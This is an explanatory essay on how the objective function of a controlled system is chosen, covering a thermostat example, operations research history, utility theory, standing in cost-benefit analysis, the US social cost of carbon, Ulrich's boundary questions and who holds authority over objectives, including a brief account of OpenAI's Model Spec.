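# Whose objectives a controlled system should optimise, and how utility theory frames the choice

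## What an objective function is and why choosing one is a value judgement

A controlled system is anything whose behaviour a person, an organisation or a machine steers towards a goal through repeated decisions. Examples range in scale from a heated room to power grids, reservoirs, irrigation networks and national economies. The controller is whoever or whatever makes the decisions, such as a thermostat, an engineer in a grid's control room or a central bank's rate-setting committee. Most controllers work by feedback. They measure the state of the system, compare it with a target, act to narrow the gap, then measure again. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler on when it reads 18, whether the cold came from an open window or a change in the weather.

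Feedback corrects departures from a target, but a controller needs an objective function to choose the target and, when the system has several aims, to decide how far to miss one for the sake of another. An objective function is a formula that scores each possible outcome so that the controller can pick the one with the best score. (Engineers often reverse the sign and call it a cost function or loss function, and the controller then picks the lowest score.) TU Delft's *Optimization origins* explains to engineering students that without an objective, a planning problem can have a vast number of feasible solutions and no best one.

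Control engineering offers many methods for reaching the best score. Deciding whose idea of a good outcome the formula should express is a different kind of question, and most of the tools for handling it come from economics.

### A thermostat with two users

Two people, A and B, share a room with one thermostat. A wants 19 degrees and B wants 23. A common way to write the cost of setting the thermostat to a temperature T is

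w(T − 19)² + (1 − w)(T − 23)²

Each bracket holds the gap between the setting and what one person wants. Squaring makes every gap positive and makes large gaps count disproportionately, so that missing by four degrees costs four times as much as missing by two. The number w, somewhere between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's discomfort, and B's discomfort gets the rest. The cost is lowest where the two pulls balance, which happens when w times the distance from 19 equals (1 − w) times the distance from 23. That gives

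T = 19w + 23(1 − w)

Equal weights (w = 0.5) give 21 degrees. Setting w to 0.25 gives 22, which is three degrees from A's preferred temperature and one from B's. Setting w to 1 ignores B's preference and gives 19.

| Setting | A's squared gap | B's squared gap | Cost, B left out | Cost, w = 0.5 | Cost, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 16 | **0** | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
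| 21 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 4 |
| 22 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 | **3** |
| 23 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose one engineer uses w = 0.5 and another uses w = 0.25. They may agree on every fact about the room and predict the same gas bill, and the same discomfort for A and for B, at each setting. No thermometer reading could prove either engineer wrong, because their predictions don't depend on w.

Better measurements can inform the choice of w but cannot settle it. Suppose the engineers fit skin sensors and find that at 21 degrees B shivers, while A only takes off a jumper. This is a reason to lower w for anyone who also holds that relief from shivering should count for more than relief from mild warmth. Most people would hold that, but it is an extra premise that does not come from the sensor data.

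Philosophers call the gap the fact–value distinction, and often trace it to David Hume's complaint in 1740 that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. For a controlled system, the factual question is what will happen if the controller takes a given action, and the value question is which of the possible results is better. Physics, statistics and surveys can help answer the factual question. What A and B want is also a fact, which a survey can uncover. Philosophers disagree about how sharp the distinction is, since words like "comfort" and "waste" both describe and evaluate, but even a blurred distinction would not make w measurable.

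The weight is the most visible choice in the formula, but whoever set it up made others. They counted A and B but not the cleaner who comes in at six. Economists would say that A and B have standing, meaning that their gains and losses enter the calculation, and that the cleaner does not. They also included temperature but left out humidity, noise and the gas bill, and they accepted 19 and 23 as the targets, though B might have been content with 21 and a thicker jumper.

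Squaring the distances is also a choice. With plain distances instead, equal weights make every setting from 19 to 23 equally good, while w = 0.25 sets the thermostat to 23, because whoever has the larger weight gets their way completely. The time horizon matters as well, since a cost added up over one evening leaves out what damp does to the walls over ten winters. Limits matter too. If the landlord forbids any setting above 20, both engineers arrive at 20, and their disagreement about w no longer affects the setting.

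Large systems involve the same choices, but they are usually less obvious. In *Value Judgments and Efficiency in Publicly Supported Research*, the agricultural economist George Ladd (1983) gave an example from grain transport. Barges on the Mississippi need dredged channels, and dredging damages breeding grounds for fish and birds. If the grain company Cargill owned the river, it could sell fishing and bird-watching rights, and a study of efficient transport would have to count any loss of those rights. Because nobody owns the river, economists frequently leave the loss out, even though dredging affects the same fish and anglers either way.

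### What "efficient" and "optimal" leave unsaid

Ladd also compared two studies of grain distribution. In one, he and a colleague looked for the system that would bring grain producers the highest net revenue. In the other, researchers looked for the system with the lowest distribution costs. Each team could call its answer efficient, and Ladd saw no value-free way to decide which had the better definition. In his account, "efficient" means efficient by the analyst's criterion and under the limits the analyst imposed. If an economist calls a policy inefficient without saying more, the listener learns only that the economist disapproves of it.

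Even an engineer's measure of efficiency depends on a value judgement, as the economist Roland McKean showed with the example of a steam engine in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953). An engine's efficiency is its useful output divided by its input. If all output counted as useful, every engine would be 100 per cent efficient, because energy is conserved. The usual figure is lower because engineers count motion as useful and warm air as waste, though in a cold workshop the warm air might count as useful too. McKean added that an engine could be poor at getting usable energy out of its fuel and still make a good profit for its owner.

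"Optimal" has the same gap in it. Both 21 and 22 degrees are optimal settings for the thermostat, each for its own w.

### How operations research ran into the question

Operations research uses the scientific method to choose among alternative means to an end. The field took shape in planning during the Second World War. In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig devised its best-known technique, linear programming, to find the best value of a simple additive objective within simple limits.

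Explicit objectives were new then. In PHPSimplex's *Dantzig interview*, Dantzig recalled that officers would say their goal was to win the war and businessmen that theirs was to make a profit, but he could never find a direct relationship between the stated goal and what people did next. They usually followed ground rules that some leader had laid down. I think writing the goal as a formula was progress for ethics as well as for planning, because people can dispute a formula more easily than a habit.

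The philosopher C. West Churchman and Dantzig quarrelled over the word "optimise" at the founding of The Institute of Management Sciences at Columbia University on 1 December 1953. "When they said optimize, I thought they meant optimize in an ethical sense," Churchman recalls in *History Lesson* (2017), published by INFORMS, the institute's successor. He found that linear programming optimised only management's idea of monetary benefit minus cost, within physical or financial limits but never ethical ones. He conceded that Dantzig had done the better job of selling.

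This is Churchman's recollection, without a reply from Dantzig, so it is better evidence of what Churchman objected to than of what Dantzig believed. The two positions may even be compatible. Linear programming allows an ethical limit or an extra term in the objective, provided somebody can write it in the required form. Churchman's complaint was more or less that the method works on whatever function the user supplies.

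The question arose at RAND, a research organisation set up by the US Army Air Forces in December 1945, because analysts needed something to measure. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, from the defence think tank CSBA, describes early hopes there of measuring "military worth" and a conference of social scientists in September 1947 where the issue came up repeatedly. RAND opened an economics department the following year under Charles Hitch. Hitch and McKean spent much of the 1950s warning colleagues about the choice of criteria, the measurable stand-ins that analysts use when they cannot observe profit, welfare or victory directly.

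McKean gave the example of a motorcycle policeman who judged a chase by how fast he was closing on the car ahead. One day a driver with a souped-up engine suddenly accelerated away. The policeman concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off to see what was wrong with it.

Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, considered a navy that judges a convoy's escort formation by the probability of keeping submarines from getting through the screen. He observed that a navy would probably score best by keeping its ships in harbour. If that is forbidden, very dense screens score best, but there would be few of them, and perhaps too little shipping would cross the Atlantic. Hitch advised suspicion of any criterion that needs one added constraint after another to stop it giving absurd results. In his experience, conclusions were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical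 model, though researchers normally reserved their long debates for the model.

In the RAND examples, everybody involved wanted the supplies to cross the ocean, so facts could show that the criterion was wrong for their own purpose. In the thermostat example, A and B have no such common purpose. Showing that a criterion is a poor measure of an agreed goal is hard, but it doesn't require anyone to give way on the goal itself.

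The economist Kenneth Boulding discussed the ethical question in *The Ethics of Rational Decision*, an address to the Operations Research Society of America in Boston on 7 May 1965. He began by separating decisions, which are deliberate changes that people bring about, from other events that change a social system, such as ageing, accidents and depreciation. Depreciation follows from an earlier decision to build the thing that is now wearing out. By this classification, the hourly switching of a thermostat is like depreciation, because it follows from somebody's earlier decision about the objective.

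### Serving the client's ends

An analyst may argue that these value judgements belong to the client, who sets the ends while the analyst finds the means. This view has considerable merit, since an elected government, for example, has a better claim than its hydrologists to decide what a reservoir is for. In *Ethics in OR/MS*, Brans and Gallo report a version from Mason, a writer on modelling ethics, in which the model builder pledges to serve the client's values as loyally as possible. Some in the profession conclude that they are responsible for the model's precision but not for what the client does with it. Others, as Mason acknowledged, think the builder must take responsibility for the total effect on humanity.

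Advice can also be conditional, as in "if you want this, do that." Such a statement is entirely factual, and McKean noted that economists often offer only this kind of advice and leave the choice to the voters.

Choosing an objective is harder when the client's stated aim is vague. McKean imagined oil companies looking for the cheapest way to store petroleum products and keep them in good condition. Good condition could be judged by gum content after two months or six, or by sediment, colour or ash, and an expert could list a dozen such variables. McKean warned that nobody would simply hand the researcher appropriate criteria.

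Hitch went further and called it a fallacy to let the customer choose the criterion, arguing that no self-respecting scientist lets a customer define the problem. Four years later, in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, Hitch (1960) denied any essential difference between means and ends. A department's end is a means for the ministry above it, so an analyst may have to help clarify the ministry's aim in order to help with the department's.

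That is sound advice where analyst and client share a higher aim against which to test the lower one, as with the convoys. Where they don't, an analyst who chooses the criterion is choosing values for other people. Ladd wanted economists to state which results and costs they had measured and which limits they had imposed, and to evaluate each policy under alternative sets of values. This seems the safer rule for public systems, and it need not add much work, since the thermostat table needed only one extra column.

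The choice of objective also depends on who the client is. Ormerod and Ulrich (2013), in *Operational research and ethics*, describe British Coal's plan in the 1980s to close pits that were losing money. The corporation's analysts had plenty to argue about when counting its own business costs: whether to remove depreciation, how much of the central overhead would really disappear with a pit, what it would cost to keep water out of the neighbouring mines, and how much redundancy pay to allow. The corporation's accounts did not include the unemployment benefit that the state would pay, the lost local taxes, the fall in spending in nearby towns, or the jobs that miners had expected their children to have.

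The unions argued that those wider costs should count. The government replied that if it accepted this for coal, it would have to support declining industries everywhere, at the expense of more productive ones. British Coal's operational researchers disagreed about the closures, though most sympathised with the miners.

An analyst who took the corporation's ends as given could have produced a faultless list of pits to close, and would have taken a side by doing so. Critics of operations research had already pointed out that only rich and powerful organisations could afford it. Appealing to the client's ends is enough to defend the claim that these pits should close if those ends are accepted, but recommending the closures also requires a reason for preferring those ends to the ones the client left out.

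### Utility and the social welfare function

Economists describe what A and B want more generally, using utilities. A utility is a number that represents how one person ranks or values an outcome. Ordinal utility records only the order. If B prefers 23 degrees to 21 and 21 to 19, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Cardinal utility also makes the sizes of the differences meaningful. The thermostat formula relies on cardinal utility, since it makes the step from 19 to 21 worth three times as much to B as the step from 21 to 23 (the squared gap falls from 16 to 4, then from 4 to 0).

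The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to construct cardinal utilities from choices between gambles. If we set B's utility at 0 for 19 degrees and 1 for 23 degrees, we can find B's utility for 21 degrees by offering a choice between 21 degrees for certain and a gamble that gives 23 degrees with probability p and 19 degrees otherwise. B takes the certain 21 degrees when p is small and the gamble when p is close to 1. B's utility for 21 degrees is the value of p at which B is indifferent between the two options.

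If squared gaps describe B's attitude to these gambles, B will switch at p = 0.75, because the gamble's average squared gap is then 0.25 × 16 = 4, the same as the squared gap at 21 degrees. If B switches at 0.6 instead, squared gaps misrepresent that attitude.

The construction works for anyone whose choices meet four conditions. First, the person can compare any two gambles. Second, these comparisons never run in a circle. Third, some change in the odds can make up for any outcome, however good or bad. Fourth, mixing the same third outcome, at the same odds, into two gambles never reverses the preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person chooses as if maximising average utility, measured on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

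Because the unit of each person's utility can be chosen freely, the problem of choosing w returns. Multiplying all of B's utilities by three leaves them describing the same choices by B. But a controller that simply adds A's utilities to B's now settles on 22 degrees instead of 21, exactly as if someone had changed w from 0.5 to 0.25. Gambles can reveal the shape of each person's preferences, but not how many of A's units one of B's is worth.

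A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking of outcomes. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938 to state precisely the value judgements that claims about maximum economic welfare depend on, and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. The thermostat formula with its sign reversed is an example; control engineers would call the unreversed formula a social cost function. Other rules combine the same utilities differently, for instance by counting only the utility of whoever is worst off. Samuelson stressed that the function could express any ethical belief that ranked every outcome consistently. A function that ignores B meets this condition, as does one that treats A and B alike.

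Many economists add the Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better than another if everyone is better off in it. This is also a value judgement, though a mild one. It rules out 25 degrees, because A and B would both prefer 23, and it rules out 17, because both would prefer 19. It can't rank the settings between 19 and 23, because any change within that range makes one person better off and the other worse off. The formula produces exactly this range of settings as w goes from 1 to 0.

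## Whose interests enter the calculation

The Pareto principle rules out 17 degrees when the formula counts only A and B. Suppose the cleaner who comes in at six gets hot while working and prefers 17. If the formula counts the cleaner too, the principle no longer rules out 17, because any warmer room leaves the cleaner worse off. With equal weights on all three people, the best setting falls from 21 degrees to about 19.7.

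Deciding whose interests count comes before choosing weights, because each weight multiplies somebody's gain or loss. Leaving the cleaner out of the formula produces the same setting as including the cleaner with a weight of zero, but readers are more likely to notice and question a zero than an omission.

### The debate over standing

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's gains and losses in money to see whether the total is positive. In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) argued that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. The paper opened the debate about "standing", a term they took from law, where it means the right to bring a case before a court. Their problem cases were foreigners, illegal immigrants, foetuses and criminals, and they saw similar trouble with future generations and non-human entities.

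Many analysts still don't ask whose interests to count. Dobes (2017), in *A Cross-Border Perspective on 'Standing' in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, cites the business case for a tram in Canberra, which listed extra income tax among the benefits. Australian income tax goes to the federal government, so the money was no gain to the territory building the tram.

Suppose a thief takes a bicycle worth £400 to both the owner and the thief. If the thief's gain counts in full, the theft has only transferred £400, and a £50 lock that would have prevented it looks like a waste. Denying thieves standing avoids this result, but it also ignores the loss to a thief who breaks a leg when a bridge collapses, which is as great as it would be for anyone else. It seems better to count the person and leave out the stolen gain. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, therefore separates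 whose preferences count from which preferences count. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, divide the subject into where the jurisdiction's boundaries lie, who counts within them, and what preferences of those people count.

Economists have proposed several tests for who has standing. The most common is citizenship, on the ground that a government answers to its own citizens. Pollution that crosses a border is a hard case. Dobes describes a leading textbook's approach to American factories that cause acid rain in Canada, which is to count what US citizens would pay to reduce the damage and ignore what Canadians would pay. Undocumented residents and visitors are also hard cases. When Dobes and his colleagues asked Australian state officials whose time they would count in judging a new road from the airport, the officials said everybody's, because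 they could not tell residents from tourists.

A related test gives standing to the people whose taxes pay for the project, which has the advantage of comparing costs and benefits for the same group. Dobes applies it to a theatre in Albury, New South Wales, about five kilometres across the Murray River from Wodonga, Victoria. If planners count only New South Wales residents, they will size the theatre for Albury's audience. It may then be too small to attract well-known performers, and Albury's residents will have to travel to Melbourne or Sydney to see them. Dobes concludes that planners in such towns should normally count residents on both sides of the border.

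Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, argues that standing is a question of legal rights. This settles the case of the thief, who has no right to the bicycle. It works less well for a Canadian who may or may not be able to sue in an American court, and it becomes circular when a government uses the analysis to decide which rights to create. The anglers on the Mississippi had no claim because nobody owned the river, but a dredging study could help decide whether somebody should have a claim.

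The broadest test gives standing to everyone the decision affects, which makes it hard to decide where to stop. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, wanted to determine standing from the value assumptions underlying cost-benefit analysis, and saw nothing about national or local borders that would justify ignoring effects beyond them.

Future people and animals are hard to accommodate under any of the tests. They pay no taxes and cannot go to court, and nobody can find out their utilities by offering them gambles. Whittington and MacRae suggest that where someone cannot express preferences, an analyst can count their welfare instead, though a third party then has to estimate what is good for them. The alternative is to count them only through living people who care about them, as in the Canadian lake case. A fish then has value only if, for example, an angler wants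 to catch it or a naturalist wants it to survive. This will seem inadequate to people who think that an animal's suffering is bad for the animal, and about right to those who think that public decisions should depend only on human wishes, a disagreement about values that facts about fish cannot settle.

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that individuals may differ about which past, present and future people, and which other forms of life, deserve consideration, and that a social welfare function can include these views in each person's utility. But counting these views cannot by itself settle who matters, because the function must first specify whose utilities it combines. For example, a poll of living people on whether the unborn should count already excludes the unborn.

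### Counting damage at home or worldwide

The choice between counting only citizens and counting everyone affected has had a large effect on climate policy in the United States. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate this, analysts run a model of the economy and climate twice, adding a little carbon dioxide the second time, and calculate the extra damage in each future year. They then reduce later damage by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate, to get its value today.

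In 2010 a working group of federal agencies under President Obama published figures that counted damage worldwide. President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the same models to produce figures for damage inside the United States only. Congress's audit office compared the two sets in GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). For a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2018 dollars, they were:

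| Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 3% | $50 |
| United States only | 3% | $7 |
| United States only | 7% | $1 |

At the same discount rate, leaving out harm to the rest of the world divides the figure by about seven. Raising the rate from 3 to 7 per cent then divides it by roughly seven again, though rounding to whole dollars makes that ratio imprecise. Attributing the whole fall from $50 to $1 to the exclusion of foreigners therefore overstates the effect of standing about sevenfold. The discount rate also matters a good deal when everyone in the world has standing. In federal figures from 2013, which EPA's *Climate Change* reproduces, a tonne emitted in 2020 costs $13 at 5 per cent and $68 at 2.5 per cent.

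A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $20 a tonne passes a cost-benefit test if each tonne avoided is valued at $50, but fails if it is valued at $7. Texas officials told GAO that worldwide figures made President Obama's plan for power stations look worth its cost when it might have brought no net benefit to the United States. Their complaint resembles the taxpayer test, since Americans would pay for the plan and foreigners would receive most of the benefit.

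Supporters of the worldwide figure rely on two different arguments. Some give foreigners standing, and hold that a flooded house in Bangladesh is a loss in the same way as a flooded house in Louisiana. Others count only Americans but argue that Americans do better if their government uses the worldwide figure, because other countries may cut their emissions in return. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports this reciprocity argument, along with doubts that other countries would fully reciprocate. Montana's utility regulator complained of "anemic global commitments" from other large emitters. If no other government responded to American policy, the reciprocity argument would fail, but the argument from standing would be unaffected.

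Even damage to Americans alone is hard to estimate, because damage abroad reaches them through trade, migration, political instability and property overseas. *Economic Damages from Climate Change to U.S. Populations* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by EPA economists in their own names, puts US damage at $40 or more for a tonne emitted in 2030, at a 2 per cent discount rate. A second method gave $31 to $85, and both methods left out many kinds of harm. The increase from EPA's earlier US-only figure for 2030, which was $8 at a 3 per cent discount rate, reflects both newer damage studies and the lower discount rate. The worldwide figures that EPA adopted in 2023 are still much higher, at $140 to $380 for the same year, depending on the discount rate.

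Federal policy has since gone back to domestic effects. In May 2025 the White House revoked the best-known worldwide figure, $190 a tonne, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. The official position in late 2026 is still that of *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, by the White House's acting regulatory chief, Clark (2025). Agencies should consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires, and should look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more. Clark expected the cases that need a money value to be "few to none", and told agencies that estimate emissions not to put a money value on the damage. In February 2026 EPA also repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which had been the basis for limiting them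 (Resources for the Future, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*).

The instruction about money values may matter more for standing than the one about domestic effects. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) acknowledged that any damage missing from its models implicitly had a value of zero. If no climate damage has a money value, the calculation leaves out harm to American farmers and homeowners as well as to everyone else. Clark thinks the estimates are so uncertain that setting them beside firmer costs would mislead the public. Such uncertainty is a fair reason to show a wide range, but it does not make zero the best estimate.

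The memorandum does not bind the states. By 2020, GAO had found nine states that called for using the earlier worldwide figures. In October 2026, Pope reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that a state governor's new energy plan refers to the social cost of carbon.

### Twelve questions about the boundary

The carbon dispute is unusually open because both sides publish their numbers. In most systems, the people who draw the boundary hardly notice doing it. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, developed critical systems heuristics in the 1980s to help people find and question these boundaries. He built on the work of Churchman, the philosopher who had quarrelled with Dantzig over the word "optimise". As Ulrich and Reynolds (2010) explain in *Critical systems heuristics*, Churchman proposed nine conditions for regarding something as a system and later extended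 them to twelve categories. Ulrich adapted the nine and replaced the last three categories with questions about people whom a system affects but does not involve.

| Source of | Who? | What? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Beneficiary | Purpose | Measure of improvement |
| Power | Decision-maker | Resources under its control | Conditions outside its control |
| Knowledge | Expert | Relevant expertise | What is supposed to guarantee success |
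| Legitimacy | Witness for those affected but not involved | Their chance to reject the planners' assumptions | How to reconcile different worldviews |

Users of critical systems heuristics ask each question twice, once about what is and once about what ought to be. Ulrich writes in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* that the two answers usually differ, and that each difference points to a boundary somebody could dispute.

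In a hypothetical irrigation scheme, an authority controls the gates that divert a river's summer flow to a group of farmers. A town downstream takes its drinking water from what is left, and a fishery lies below the town.

The beneficiaries are the farmers, and the measure of improvement is the yearly value of their crops. The townspeople would say the beneficiaries should include everyone who depends on the river. Ulrich defines the decision-maker as whoever can change the measure of improvement, which here is the authority's board, not the engineer at the gates. The expert is a hydrologist, though the fishers may know better which weeks matter for spawning. The supposed guarantee of success is a model based on the last thirty years of rainfall, which may not predict the next thirty well.

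Nobody at the authority speaks for the fishery, so the question of who currently acts as its witness has no answer. The fishers also have no opportunity to challenge the farmers' assumption that water reaching the sea is wasted. The table gives invented yearly values, in thousands of pounds, for four plans.

| Share of summer flow diverted | Farmers' gain | Town's loss | Fishery's loss | Total, farmers only | Total, farmers and town | Total, all three |
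|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 60 | **100** | 60 | 0 |
| 60% | 90 | 15 | 45 | 90 | **75** | 30 |
| 40% | 70 | 5 | 15 | 70 | 65 | **50** |
| 20% | 40 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 35 |

The best plan diverts 80 per cent of the flow if only the farmers count, 60 per cent if the town counts as well, and 40 per cent if all three groups count. All three calculations weight every pound equally and use the same forecasts of crops, water and fish. If people who will fish the river in fifty years also count, and diverting 40 per cent rather than 20 per cent would cost them more than £15,000 a year, the best plan diverts 20 per cent.

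The boundary also affects which plans anyone thinks of. Suppose a fish ladder and a screen at the intake would cost £10,000 a year and cut the fishery's loss at 60 per cent from £45,000 to £5,000. That plan would total 60, better than any plan in the table, but an authority that counted only farmers would have no reason to look for it.

Ulrich and Reynolds describe two uses of the questions. Reynolds applied them to three rural planning projects in Botswana that aimed to rely more on local people's knowledge, to see whose interests the projects had favoured and whose they had pushed aside. In Guyana, both men worked with Makushi Amerindians, who are affected by many land-use projects but not directly involved in them. One student told Ulrich that interviewees liked the substance of the questions but found them wordy and inaccessible. Ulrich replied that the short forms are enough once people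 understand the intent.

Ulrich thinks the boundary should be chosen democratically, once everyone can see what each proposal leaves out. The method does not determine where it should go, and he denies that any method could. On his view, the irrigation authority would publish all three totals before its board voted.

### Whether "everyone affected" has a limit

When Trumbull argued that effects across a border should count, Whittington and MacRae asked how far from the border an analyst should go. Dobes, who recounts the exchange, adds that without some link between payers and beneficiaries, the count could extend to the whole world. The count for the irrigation scheme could easily expand in the same way, because the scheme affects the shops where the farmers spend their income, growers abroad who sell the same crops, and eventually almost all consumers of food.

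Trumbull replied that he saw no reason to ignore effects merely because they fall on the other side of a border. This is a good defence of the principle, but an analyst with limited time must still leave some effects out. The European Commission's guide to cost-benefit analysis, which Dobes quotes, gives standing to those whom a project "significantly" affects. One way to make "significantly" precise is to ask whether the missing effects could change the decision. With all three groups counted, the 40 per cent plan leads the next best by £15,000 a year. The analyst can leave out effects that together shift the comparison by less than that, however many people they affect.

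The word "together" is essential because a tonne of carbon dioxide does only a tiny amount of harm to any one foreigner. A rule that ignored small effects person by person would ignore all of these harms, which add up to about six-sevenths of the $50. An analyst therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the total effect outside the boundary before deciding to exclude it.

When it is unclear who has rights, Zerbe proposed calculating the result under each view. Dobes objects that having two answers doesn't help a decision-maker choose between them. That is true when the answers conflict, though the decision-maker then at least knows that the plan depends on who has rights. When the answers agree, nobody has to settle that question. Krutilla likewise recommends using both country-level and worldwide figures in *Seven recommendations for pricing greenhouse gas emissions*.

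Some economists prefer a compromise in which outsiders count for less than insiders. Dobes had heard that analysts in New South Wales commonly apply a weight of 0.4 to benefits for people without standing. This includes outsiders, but somebody still has to decide which ones to count and why their weight should be 0.4 rather than 0.3 or 1.

### Being counted and having a say

A person can have standing in the calculation without taking part in the decision. Whittington and MacRae list several ways of having standing: participating, having one's preferences counted, having one's welfare counted, and being represented by someone one did not choose. The worldwide carbon figure, for example, counted people in Bangladesh who had no vote on it. In its 2003 guidance to agencies, the US Office of Management and Budget recognised that future citizens cannot take part in choices that affect them, and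 concluded that today's society must give their interests some consideration.

People can also have a say without having their own interests counted. The irrigation authority's hydrologist helps to shape the plan but might not farm, fish or live in the town. In Ulrich and Reynolds's terms, the hydrologist is involved, while the fishers are affected but not involved.

People whose interests are counted but who have no say depend on someone else's estimate of what they stand to lose. If the authority values the fishery at the market price of its catch, it will leave out the fish that families eat rather than sell, which a fisher at the meeting could have pointed out. Being heard doesn't guarantee that their interests will be protected either, because a board with nine farmers and one fisher can listen to the fisher and still divert 80 per cent of the water.

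The most consequential choice is whose gains and losses to count. Dobes criticises a textbook by Campbell and Brown for leaving that choice to the decision-maker. Under that rule, a government could include the pensioners who benefit from a project and leave out the taxpayers who fund it.

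## Who has the authority to set the objective

The authority over a controlled system is the person or body that sets its objective function. If an irrigation scheme's plans are judged by the value of crops, the authority is whoever chose that measure. The controller may be someone else, such as the engineer who operates the gates. Who should have this authority is a separate question from whose interests count, since a board could take everyone's interests into account without consulting them.

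The usual candidates for setting the objective are the owner or client who pays, the government in office, the people affected (through their own preferences), experts, and a fair procedure such as a vote. Most large systems mix them. A reservoir's objective may have been set partly by the water company's shareholders, partly by a regulator and partly by an engineer who has since retired.

### The owner or client who pays

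A landlord who pays the gas bill has a good claim to set the thermostat, because whoever pays for waste has a reason to avoid it. Ownership also lets people with different values live side by side without agreeing on a common objective. For example, one household can heat its rooms to 23 degrees while its neighbour heats theirs to 17.

An owner's claim to set the objective weakens as more of the consequences fall on other people. British Coal paid to run its pits, but miners' families and nearby towns stood to suffer much of the harm from closing them. The claim is weaker still where those people cannot leave. A customer who finds a café too cold can try the one next door, but few households can choose another river or power grid. An owner's authority also rests on the law, which can require a landlord to keep tenants' rooms at 18 degrees or more, so somebody still has to decide how far that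 authority should extend.

A current example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Developers who build on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within whatever room is left. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that when instructions conflict, those with higher authority take priority.

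The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec is the only source of instructions at the highest level, called "root". The Spec also denies this authority to the model, on the grounds that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would be substituting its own judgement for that person's. A user's aims therefore count for a great deal, but only within limits that a private company has set.

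One reason for such limits is that a user who asks for help with a bomb should not be the one to decide, because the victims would be other people. But effects on other people are also a reason not to let one company set the limits alone. The October revision moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted this but passed on an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice. Side effects can harm people who are neither developers nor users, and the chain of command has no level for them.

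### The government in office

Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian economist who shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969, wanted governments to write their objectives down as formulas. In a lecture to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he described a preference function that belongs to the authority that actually decides, whether that is "a junta of powerful men or a democratic parliament". He distinguished it sharply from the welfare function that economists discuss in "a very abstract part of economic theory".

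A preference function describes a particular person's preferences. An economist can ask a finance minister how much extra unemployment would be acceptable in return for a better trade balance, as Frisch did in interviews with politicians, and can compare the answer with what the minister later does. Such evidence can show that the economist's description is wrong. The social welfare function of Bergson and Samuelson expresses an ethical view about how to rank outcomes. Nobody in power need hold that view, so evidence about ministers cannot refute it.

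This realism has practical advantages. The function belongs to people who can act on it, and Frisch expected each political party would have to recognise the consequences of its attitude and admit them publicly. For example, a party that wants low taxes, full employment and an untouched river would have to show how much of each it would give up for the others.

The preference function does not justify the plan it ranks first. Suppose a junta runs the irrigation scheme, its officers own the farms, and they care nothing for the town or the fishery. Their preference function ranks the 80 per cent plan first. An analyst who reports this has described the officers' aims correctly but has given the townspeople no reason to accept the plan.

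An elected government that depended on farmers' votes might have exactly the same preference function as the junta. Most people would still think the elected government had the better claim to set the objective, but their reasons would be how it came to power and how it could lose it, and the function contains neither. By contrast, a welfare function might give the townspeople a reason to accept it, such as that a pound lost counts equally whoever loses it, but nobody has to carry it out.

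The case for an elected government is that voters can remove it, and that it has to weigh the river against hospitals, roads and defence, which a water company or a panel of hydrologists does not. Its main weakness is that the objective can change with the election result, even for a power station that may outlast ten governments. The official cost of carbon changed in this way in the United States after the change of president in 2017. The risk of such changes is one reason why governments delegate some decisions to bodies such as central banks. Elections are also a crude way to consult people about any one system, because a voter who chose a party for its schools policy may not support its plans for the river.

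### The people affected

Arguably, the objective should come from the preferences of the people who will live with the results, because they know things about their own lives that a minister doesn't and their welfare is at stake. Something like this already happens in British health care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to pay for, uses surveys in which people value different states of health on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. Manski regards this as a remarkable case of a real planner basing large decisions on measured preferences.

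Manski also shows why preferences do not add up to an objective by themselves. The United States Constitution refers twice to promoting or providing for the general welfare but does not define it, and neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has since clarified it. Economists cannot infer the meaning from a consensus, because Americans do not broadly agree on what the country should try to achieve. Samuelson had left it to society to supply the value judgements in a welfare function. Society has not done so, and economists therefore conjecture the function, typically by adding up the utilities of people whom they assume to be alike and to care only about themselves.

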